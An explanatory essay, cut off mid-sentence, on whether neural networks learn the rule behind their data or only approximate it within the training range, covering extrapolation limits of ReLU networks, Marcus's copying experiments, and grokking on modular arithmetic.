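# Do neural networks learn the formula behind their data, or only fit the range they were trained on?

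## What counts as learning a rule

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside it until its outputs match the answers in the examples. Often those answers follow a rule, meaning a compact formula or procedure that gives the right output for every valid input, including inputs that weren't in the examples. For instance, the formula y = x² gives the area of any square with side x, and addition gives the sum of any two integers. Researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether a network that fits such examples has learned the rule or only a function that resembles it in the range the examples came from.

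Three ways of predicting from the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) show the difference.

| Method | Answer at x = 2.6 | Answer at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Return the nearest stored answer | 9 | 9 |
| Join the points with straight lines and continue the last one | 7.0 | 44 |
| Apply the rule x² | 6.76 | 100 |

All three give the right answer at the four training points. Returning the nearest stored answer is barely more than memorisation, which is storing the training answers in a form that doesn't help with new inputs. A strict memoriser would have no answer at 2.6. Joining the points gives a local approximation, which is a function that is close to the rule where there were training examples but is not guaranteed to be close elsewhere.

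More examples would make the straight lines fit the curve much better between 0 and 3 without bringing them much closer to the rule. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, sum up the point as "Accurate is not exact". Between two neighbouring points a distance h apart, a straight line misses the curve x² by at most h²/4. With points one unit apart, the largest error is 0.25. With points every 0.1, it is a hundred times smaller, 0.0025, which is too small for most tests to detect. At x = 10, though, the extra points only move the answer from 44 to 50.3, while the correct value is 100.

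### Networks, training and held-out examples

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, the most common kind, that function outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input unchanged. The nonlinearity is essential because without it, any number of layers would collapse into a single linear layer (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

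Three ReLU units are enough to join the four points:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

This gives 0, 1, 4 and 9 at the training points, 7.0 at 2.6 and 44 at 10. The graph bends only at 0, 1 and 2, so it is a straight line beyond 2.

In practice, training finds the weights by starting from random values and computing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the training answers, often the average squared error. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the whole model is f(x) = w·x, the only example is (2, 4), and w starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is −8, so a step of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 raises w to 1.4, and the squared error drops to 1.44. Training a real network repeats this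 step many times, on thousands to billions of weights at once. The loss contains only the training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the output at x = 10, which depends on whatever weights training produces.

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network has learned a rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which large networks fitted random labels perfectly. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks must have memorised them. Yet networks of the same kind also did well on new examples when they were trained on real labels.

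A network that has only memorised its training examples does badly when tested on examples held out of training. But held-out examples usually come from the same range as the training examples, so a network can pass by approximating the rule well within that range, without having learned it. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on slightly noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2. Its error was about 1% inside that range, but between 2 and 10 it was 85% of the average size of the true values.

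### What universal approximation guarantees

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) proved that a network with a single layer of S-shaped units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, as closely as we like. Later work extended the result to ReLU and many other units, and to any bounded region that includes its edges. Since x² is continuous, for any tolerance, some network matches it that closely on [0, 1], or on [0, 1000].

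The guarantee stops at the edge of the interval because of how the approximation is built. Zhao gives a construction from units that switch from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. To approximate x² on [0, 1], a network can divide the interval into 200 equal steps, with one unit at each step adding the amount x² has grown since the previous step. The resulting staircase stays within 0.01 of x² everywhere on the interval. No more units switch on after the last step, so at x = 10 the staircase is still at 0.99, while x² is 100.

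A bigger network does not remove the restriction. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for inputs of any size, but it covers functions that approach zero far from the origin, and x² grows without bound. The classical theorem also leaves open how many units a given function needs and whether training will find the right weights. Zhao separates three questions: whether a good network exists, whether training reaches it, and whether a network that fits the sample also does well on new data. Cybenko answered the first for a bounded region.

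### The dispute over interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation is predicting inside the training range, and extrapolation is predicting outside it. The two are easy to tell apart when the input is a single number. If the training points run from 0 to 3, predicting the output at 2.6 is interpolation and predicting it at 10 is extrapolation. The meaning of "inside" is less obvious when the input is a photograph made of thousands of numbers.

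One answer uses the convex hull, which Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, defines as the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined interpolation as a new point falling inside this hull, and found that it almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, a new point is likely to land in the hull only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points. For d = 100, that is about eleven trillion points.

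Real images behave in a similar way. Balestriero and colleagues ran ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs, through a trained image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that working image models extrapolate all the time, that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do, and that the field needs better definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, under this definition, doing well on new high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the data come from the same source as the training data.

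Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull had been computed in the wrong space. The image classifiers in that study had 128 units in the last layer before the output. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress those 128 values into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull in this smaller space. Even there, hull membership predicted accuracy poorly, and closeness to training examples predicted it better. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) is consistent with this, since it found that test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lay outside the training hull but not far from it.

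Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, and that seems correct, since they measured in different spaces. The hull is mostly irrelevant to whether a network has learned a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, use a more helpful boundary, the region the training examples were drawn from. A new photograph from the same source then counts as inside, even if it falls outside the hull.

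That boundary still depends on how the input is written. Freeborn describes a test by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. It handled other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8. But in binary every even number ends in 0, so for a network that reads binary digits, the last digit would never vary during training. Ord has a separate name, hyperpolation, for predictions in a direction along which the examples never varied.

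### Five kinds of evidence

A network can score well inside its training range with only a local approximation of the formula, so researchers look for other evidence that it has learned the rule. They use five main kinds, and a network can show one but not another.

Some rules have only finitely many inputs. Addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 4 = 1, is an example of modular addition. Its table has 144 cells, and experimenters usually train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. Memorising the training cells gives no answers for the others, so high accuracy on the unseen cells rules out pure memorisation. A middling score is harder to interpret. Because a + b = b + a, a network that had learned only this symmetry could fill in every unseen cell whose mirror image was in training. A perfect score shows that the network has learned the rule for that table, but not whether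 it can add on a thirteen-hour clock or do ordinary addition with larger numbers.

For rules over ordinary numbers, the obvious test is an input outside the training range, such as x = 10 in the opening example. Accuracy just outside that range is weak evidence that a network has learned the rule. At x = 3.1, the joined-up lines give 9.5 where the rule gives 9.61, a miss of about 1%. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that trained networks in scientific computing often predict well much further beyond their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply, and it derives how far this is possible for smooth functions.

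A network can also pass a test far outside its training range because its built-in tendency matches the target. ReLU networks continue in straight lines outside that range, and Xu and colleagues found that they extrapolate well when the target is linear and the training data cover enough directions, but fail on quadratics. Rocha and colleagues make the same point with |x|, the size of a number regardless of its sign. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero gets |x| right at any distance, because the straight continuation happens to be correct. The network does compute the rule in that case, but its success is no reason to expect it to find x², and would be more impressive from a network with no built-in tendency towards the right answer.

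A slightly different test uses longer inputs than those in training. Column addition works for numbers of any length, so a network trained on five-digit sums can be tested on ten-digit ones, where the digits are familiar and only the number of steps is new. Success, known as length generalisation, suggests that the network has a step it can repeat, though success at ten digits does not guarantee success at a hundred. Failure is also ambiguous, because a network might add each column correctly but lose track of which column it is on. Success may also depend partly on knowledge of the task that people built into the network or its inputs. Xu and colleagues did this with graph neural networks, which process points joined by links, by building in the nonlinear steps of tasks such as finding shortest paths. The networks got good results on larger graphs than those in training.

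Looking inside the network avoids some of these problems. The weights of the three-unit network above show that it has no bend after 2, so a reader can predict its wrong answer at x = 10 without running it. Large networks are far harder to read, and an account of one part may leave out another part that also affects the output. The network also may not use what the researcher has found. Freeborn sets four conditions for saying that a system understands some property of its target. The system must contain an adequate internal model, the model must track the property without memorising it, stable principles must connect the model's terms to the target's, and the system must be able to derive its predictions from the model. A quantity that merely appears in the activations, the values the units output, does not meet the last condition. A better test is to change that quantity and check whether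 the output changes as the rule requires.

Finally, a system may produce an explicit formula. This is the easiest evidence to inspect, because anyone can run the formula on any input and see how compact it is. If the system also makes its own predictions, it may not use the formula to make them, so the formula and the predictions need separate tests. A formula can also be only a local approximation. Aguilar and colleagues applied SINDy, a method that builds a short formula out of candidate terms, to the wave sin x between −π and π. Given only x as input, it fitted the wave with an error that rounded to 0.0%, but its error between π and 3π was above 9,999%. When they supplied sin x and cos x as the inputs instead, the error outside the range was also 0.0%.

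## The view that networks fit only the range they were trained on

The best-known argument for this view comes from the even-number experiment mentioned earlier. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had ten inputs, one layer of ten hidden units, and ten outputs. It copied the numbers correctly after training on all 1,024 of them, but after training on only the even numbers, it failed on the odd ones in a consistent way. For example, given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s followed by a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the step size, or the order of the examples did not help.

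People find the task trivial. When Marcus informally asked adults about a five-digit version, they consistently expected 11111 to produce 11111. In his account, people represent the rule with a variable, so that the output is x for any input x, and they can apply it to numbers they have never seen. But because every training answer ended in 0, the examples fit the rule "copy the other digits and write 0 at the end" equally well. Marcus accepts that the network's answer is a reasonable induction, but he objects that people don't generalise that way, so the network is a poor model of human generalisation.

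The network fails because of how training changes its weights. In the standard procedure, each weight changes by the step size times an error signal from the unit it feeds times the value coming in along that connection. If an input is always 0, this product is always 0, so the weights leading from that input keep their random starting values. The weights leading into an output unit change according to that unit's error, not the errors of the other outputs. The correct value for the last output was 0 in every example, so training pushed that output towards 0 whatever the other digits were. The changes that made the other nine outputs copy their digits did not make the last one copy its own.

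Marcus tested whether seeing the last digit vary in one task would help a network with another task. He first trained the network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the order of the digits using only even numbers. It still did not reverse odd numbers correctly.

The result depends on how the number is written. Marcus (2003) points out in *Relations between Variables* that a network could instead have one input, which holds the whole number, and one output. Such a network has only one weight to learn, and once training sets it to 1, the network copies every number, odd or even, of any size. *Relations between Variables* therefore claims only that when a network spreads a number over several inputs, standard training doesn't extend a rule from the inputs that varied to one that didn't. It rejects the simpler claim that networks can't represent rules.

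*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) proves a similar point for the task of judging whether two letters are the same. Suppose that Y and Z never appear in training and that each letter has its own input. Swapping Y and Z in the second position then leaves all the training examples unchanged, so a learner that treats its inputs alike before training must give YY and YZ the same rating, even though only YY is a matching pair. Networks had partial success on new letters when the letters were encoded with shared inputs.

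### Continuing x² in a straight line

When the input is an ordinary number, the problem takes a different form. The three-unit ReLU network from the previous section, which joins the points from (0, 0) to (3, 9), has a slope of 1 up to x = 1, 3 up to x = 2 and 5 from there on. Beyond x = 2 it computes 5x − 6, so its error is

x² − (5x − 6) = (x − 2)(x − 3).

This expression gives the error inside and outside the training range. Between 2 and 3, the error is largest in size at x = 2.5, where it is 0.25. Beyond 3 both factors grow, and the error reaches 8 × 7 = 56 at x = 10 and 9,506 at x = 100. A polynomial that matches sin x near zero also has large errors far from zero.

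The error between training points has a similar form for any smooth curve f. Let a and b be neighbouring points a distance h apart, and let L be the straight line that joins the curve at those points. Pick any x between them, and choose the number K that makes

g(t) = f(t) − L(t) − K(t − a)(t − b)

equal to zero at t = x. Then g is zero at a, x and b. Between any two zeros of a smooth function there is a point where its slope is zero, so the slope of g is zero at two points at least. By the same argument, the second derivative of g, which is the rate at which its slope changes, is zero at some point c between those two. L is straight, so its second derivative is 0, and the second derivative of (t − a)(t − b) is 2. That leaves f″(c) = 2K, where f″ is the second derivative of f. Since g(x) = 0,

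f(x) − L(x) = ½·f″(c)·(x − a)(x − b).

The size of (x − a)(x − b) is greatest at the midpoint, where it is h²/4. The error is therefore at most h²·max|f″|/8. For x², f″ is 2 everywhere, which gives the limit of h²/4 quoted earlier.

Outside the training range, extra points only bring the last line closer to the curve's tangent at x = 3. That tangent is 6x − 9, so no number of extra points between 0 and 3 can raise the prediction at x = 10 above 51.

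A network doesn't have to continue its last line, either. Adding a fourth unit, 8·max(0, x − 3), changes nothing at the training points or between them, because the unit outputs 0 up to x = 3. At x = 10, it raises the answer from 44 to 100, the rule's value. But at x = 20 the network gives 230 where the rule gives 400, and with −8 in place of 8 it would give −12 at x = 10. All these networks have the same training loss. Plain gradient descent would also leave the extra unit's weights unchanged, because a unit that outputs 0 on every example gets no correction. Marcus's unused input kept its starting weights for much the same reason. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) states that, in general, the training data don't fix a ReLU network's slope beyond its last bend.

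### How trained networks continue

Training could in principle favour a better continuation than the hand-built network's. Xu and colleagues proved that it doesn't for an idealised ReLU network. Choose a direction v from the origin and move outwards along it, so that the input is t·v for larger and larger t. The theorem states that for any further distance h,

f((t + h)·v) − f(t·v) → β·h as t → ∞,

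where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. In other words, equal steps outwards end up adding equal amounts, so the network becomes linear. Its slope is within ε of β once t is of order 1/ε.

Any ReLU network with finitely many units eventually becomes linear, because it has only finitely many bends. This could happen far from the data, but the theorem also gives the rate at which the network approaches linearity. In experiments, Xu and colleagues found that networks became linear almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to their predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

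Networks can extrapolate linear rules when the training region extends in every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the same idealised network converges to the correct linear rule as examples accumulate. With a single input, for example, the rules y = x and y = |x| agree on all positive numbers, and a ReLU network can compute either, so positive examples alone can't determine the correct output for negative ones. In experiments with several inputs, the errors were much larger when one input stayed constant during training or when some inputs took only one sign.

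Both proofs assume a single hidden layer, squared error, infinitely many hidden units, random starting weights with a particular scaling, and infinitely small training steps. Under those assumptions, training is equivalent to kernel regression, a method that makes predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Real networks are finite, and their internal features can change a lot during training, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them. But Xu and colleagues found the same straight-line behaviour in finite ReLU networks of various depths and widths, so the assumptions are less of a concern for ReLU networks.

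Rocha and colleagues also measured the error inside the training range. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on x², using eight widths and three runs at each. Joining points on the curve with straight lines gives a maximum error of h²/4, where h is the spacing between points. Moving each line down by half its largest error reduces the maximum to h²/8, the lowest that straight pieces can achieve. All 24 trained networks had maximum errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times this optimum, and 23 did worse than joining points with the same number of pieces.

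More data did help within the range. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with twelve hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. Nearly all of the improvement came from placing the bends better. Twelve bends make at most thirteen pieces, and by the formula for the optimum, the largest error with thirteen pieces is at least about 0.027, however much data the network gets.

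Even errors that small can grow large when one calculation feeds into the next. Suppose each of twenty steps doubles any error it receives and adds an error of 0.0001. The final error can then reach about 105. A step that computes its rule exactly adds no error of its own.

The straight-line argument applies to ReLU networks, but many current networks use smoother units. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with two kinds of smooth unit on x² between −3 and 3. One kind, the sigmoid, is S-shaped and levels off in both directions, so a network built from sigmoids levels off too. The sigmoid network leveled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while x² is 9 at both edges of the training range and keeps growing outside it.

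A single unit of GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in transformers, grows in one direction and flattens towards zero in the other, but a network of them can grow in both. Because x² rises on both sides, fitting it normally takes some units that face right and some that face left, and two opposite units with equal weights add up to a curve that grows like |x|. In a network of 64 GELU units, 34 faced one way and 30 the other, and the slopes far out were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network gave about 1,100, where x² is 40,000. Fourteen of fifteen such networks grew on both sides. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed x² better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, so a test that stopped at 6 would have been misleading.

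Agreement among several networks doesn't provide much reassurance either. Rocha and colleagues trained a group of ReLU networks on a rule in which the output falls with the square of the distance from a centre. At distances outside the training range, their average error was 2.42, but they differed from one another by only about 9% of that, so they were all wrong in nearly the same way.

### Exactness as an explanation

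To account for these results, Rocha and colleagues argue that a system generalises outside its training range only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. They mean that its parts and operations match those of the process, so that the two agree on every valid input by construction rather than through fitting. For a trained network, they say, this requires that the network can represent the rule exactly and that the training data are enough to distinguish that rule from everything else the network can represent.

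A finite ReLU network can represent |x| exactly but not x², because it can only make straight pieces. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training examples that cover only three of them don't determine where the other forty-seven are. Marcus's copying task failed for the same reason. His network could represent copying ten digits, which is a linear operation, but training on even numbers didn't determine how to handle the last digit. Adding odd numbers to the training set solved that problem, whereas no set of examples can make a finite ReLU network compute x² everywhere.

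The criterion partly restates what it is meant to explain. If "generalises" means giving exactly the right answer on every input, then a system that generalises computes the rule, and the criterion is true almost by definition. If good enough answers count, the criterion is false as it stands. Rocha and colleagues themselves note that a network that levels off will stay close to a target that levels off, even if it has learned nothing about the region outside its training range. In *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), an ordinary network tested outside its training range had an average squared error of only 0.0018 on tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards −1 and 1, but 1.172 on a sine wave, which also stays between −1 and 1. Always answering 0 would give an error of about 0.5 over full cycles of the sine wave.

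One test that Rocha and colleagues propose for refuting their position has the same weakness. They would accept as a counterexample a system that relies on a fitted approximation but exactly matches a rule that isn't made of straight pieces, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. Anyone who produced such a system could expect to be told that it must contain an equivalent representation.

The criterion is more useful for making predictions. A network's design determines which functions it can compute exactly, so a researcher can say before training which rules it could continue correctly. Much of the evidence fits these predictions. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units extrapolated tanh, if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Networks with units that square their input extrapolated quadratics. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial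 and Kernel Regression* compares methods for predicting behaviour on one side of a phase transition, an abrupt change of state, from data on the other. Every neural design it covers did worse than fitting a polynomial, with relative errors two to twenty times as large. Several of those designs replaced the straight-line continuation with another, such as an oscillation, that was also wrong.

But another of the results from Xu and colleagues shows that exact representability isn't enough. The networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics when they had two layers and failed when they had four. The deeper network can still represent x² if its units have the usual adjustable constants, because squaring units can pass a value u through a layer unchanged:

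u = ((u + 1)² − (u − 1)²)/4.

Enough noise-free examples would also determine the answer, since only one polynomial of limited degree passes through all of them. So both conditions can hold and the network can still fail. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the higher powers of x that extra layers introduce. A stray term of 0.001·x⁸ adds at most 0.001 to the error between −1 and 1, but it adds 100,000 at x = 10. Rocha and colleagues' claim that a network succeeds again as soon as it can represent the rule is too strong. Success also depends on which of the nearly equivalent fits training finds, which the criterion barely addresses.

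### Whether scale or more data would help

Adding units to a ReLU network fitting x² reduces its error inside the training range, but outside that range the network still continues in a straight line. The theorem from Xu and colleagues already assumes infinitely many units. Size is therefore not the obstacle in this case, although a common reply is that these networks are small and that larger ones with more data will do better.

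Widening the training range helps because fewer inputs then fall outside it, but the network still errs beyond the new edge. Suppose a network is trained on squaring, with examples dense from 0 up to some number R, and continues along the tangent at R. At 2R it gives 3R² instead of 4R², an error of 25% whether R is 3 or 3 million. This doesn't matter to someone who never needs to square a number above R, which is why local approximations are so useful in practice. However, the number of straight pieces needed to cover the range grows quickly with the number of inputs. Rocha and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below ε with d inputs takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. With ε = 0.01, that is about ten pieces for one input, a hundred for two, and ten billion for ten.

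Marcus made a similar argument. He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose", and it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". He argued that training on 999 words in this pattern would not help with the thousandth, because each word had its own unit. This is convincing for the networks he studied, but it depends on words having separate units, and the results on letters show that letting items share units can change the outcome.

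Marcus believes the argument carries over to large language models. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that such models approximate how people use language and that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". He thinks adding data has not fixed the underlying problem. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), he extended the argument to models that write out intermediate reasoning, citing their failures on longer versions of puzzles. He granted that many people fail on those too. The results describe particular models from 2025 and are weak evidence about later ones.

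The theory gives less support for this extension than for the claim about small networks. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about runaway errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard size. Transformers use normalisation. Rocha and colleagues also cite experiments by Kang and colleagues in which networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant answer on unfamiliar data instead of continuing along a straight line. They count this as the same failure, since the constant isn't the rule either, and they argue that transformers share the limits of the small ordinary network inside each of their blocks. But a limit on one component need not limit the whole system. In column addition, for example, each step involves two digits and a carry, which makes only 200 cases. A component could get all 200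 right without leaving its training range, and a system that applied it repeatedly could add numbers of any length.

More data might also help a network extrapolate by changing how it represents the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of unlabelled data can teach a network useful nonlinear features that hold beyond the range of its labelled examples. If one of those features were x², the remaining task would be linear, and a ReLU network can extrapolate that. Rocha and colleagues say it would count against their own view if performance outside the training range kept improving with more data or a larger network, on a rule that the network can't represent exactly.

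## The view that networks can find the rule: evidence from grokking

Support for the view that networks can find the rule comes mainly from small arithmetic tables. Networks have filled in these tables perfectly, and researchers have worked out from the networks' weights how they do it. Most of this work uses modular addition, the clock arithmetic described earlier. The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by p, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Each number has only p possible values, so the whole rule fits in a table of p² cells, or 9,409 cells for p = 97.

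Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the network design behind today's language models, to fill in such tables. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about digits or about which numbers were larger. In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. It got nearly all the training cells right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those cells right. Power and colleagues called this late jump in held-out accuracy grokking. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, they found it by accident when a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

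The delay depends on how much of the table the network sees. Another table gave the result of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the network saw 25 to 30% of that table, removing another 1% of the data raised the typical time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. With much larger shares, accuracy on the training and held-out cells rises together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 because the delay disappears with more.

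### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one of these networks gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 cells of the addition table modulo 113, and it became accurate on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The shortcut of using a + b = b + a can't explain this accuracy, because only about 30% of the held-out cells had their mirror image in the training data.

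The network begins by turning each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn and k, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The network stores the angle as its cosine and sine. It then adds the two angles, A and B, using the standard identities

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B.

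Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

and picks the answer with the highest score. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so the right answer always wins. Going round the circle does the work of taking the remainder.

In the sum 5 + 4 modulo 7, each unit at frequency 1 is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The table gives the score of every possible answer at this frequency and at the other two available modulo 7.

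| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At frequency 1, the answers 1 and 3 are fairly close behind. The other frequencies also give 2 a score of 1, but they put different wrong answers in second place, so adding the scores widens the gap. Adding the scores matters more when p is large. Modulo 113, each frequency gives some wrong answer a score over 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the right answer totals 5 and the closest wrong one about 2.6.

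Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network, and found that its answers depend on the angles. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, and keeping only those five cut it by 70%. When they blocked the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than guessing.

The network's arithmetic is only approximate, and the five cosines account for 95% of the variation in its scores. Small errors would be a problem for x², where the output itself has to be the right number. In a table, the network only has to give the right answer the highest score, so small errors don't change its output. An approximate computation can therefore give exactly the right output in every cell of a finite table, which limits the argument by Rocha and colleagues that fitted approximations can't be exact.

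Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found the same identities in a very different network. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. This one received pictures of two letters standing for numbers modulo 23 and had to draw the letter for their sum. Kim and colleagues trained it on 90% of the pairs and held out both orders of every test pair. The model still grokked, although it could not answer a + b by recalling b + a.

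### Other procedures for the same table

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that networks can also fill in the table in another way. They called the procedure above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza procedure also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the average of the two points. That average lies on the line that halves the angle between them, so its direction gives half the sum of the two angles. From this the network computes the score

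|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it is zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre of the circle, even though their sums are different (8 and 10). Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the table right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

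Small differences in a network's design determine which procedure it learns. An ordinary transformer learned the Clock, and a version with its attention held constant learned the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which sets how much each position draws on others. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

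Both procedures count as the rule in the sense used here because they are compact and, with enough circles, give the right answer in every cell. But Quanta Magazine reports that only about 40% of the solutions the team found were versions of either, and that the team could not decipher the rest. A perfect held-out score from one of the undeciphered networks still rules out memorisation, but the procedure behind it is unknown.

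### Why the right answers come late

Nanda and colleagues used the finished network's five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples and did not use these frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the part of the network that used them grew steadily, but held-out accuracy stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy jumped only at the end of this gradual change, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised part shrank. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that measures like this are derived from the completed mechanism, so they can't predict a jump in a network that nobody has yet reverse-engineered.

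One explanation of why the memorised part shrinks relies on weight decay, a common addition to training that makes every weight slightly smaller at each step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) notes that the usual loss for choosing among answers keeps falling as the right answer's score pulls further ahead. Training therefore pushes the scores up while weight decay pushes the weights down, which favours whatever part of the network produces high scores from small weights. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of cells to store grows. The general procedure develops more slowly, but the weights it needs stay the same size however many cells there are. So the network memorises first and later shifts to the general procedure, which can produce the same scores with smaller weights.

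Memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the rule when there are few enough training cells. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a small part of the table, and it did. Below a certain number of cells, accuracy on the rest of the table fell almost to zero. That number was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had also predicted. They then trained 200 new networks on slightly more cells than this, and at least six ended with middling accuracy, which the theory allows when the two solutions need weights of about the same size. These successful predictions of new behaviour are good evidence for the theory. The experiments also show that training favours the rule because it needs smaller weights, and that a network can lose a rule it has learned.

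Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues had none. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, so the two sets of results conflict on whether it is necessary. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also mildly favors the general solution, but they leave open why that solution takes longer to develop.

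Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. Many solutions with large weights fit the training data, but the ones that generalise are concentrated around a particular smaller size, w_c. A network that starts at a larger size w₀ quickly finds a nearby solution that fits. After that, weight decay of strength γ shrinks the weights as w₀·e^(−γt), which reaches w_c at

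t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay, and in a small test the delay did vary this way. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 training images. They nearly removed it from arithmetic by keeping the weights small. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) changed the length of the delay by rescaling the starting weights, with the same data and network design.

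But the weights don't have to shrink. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. They explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

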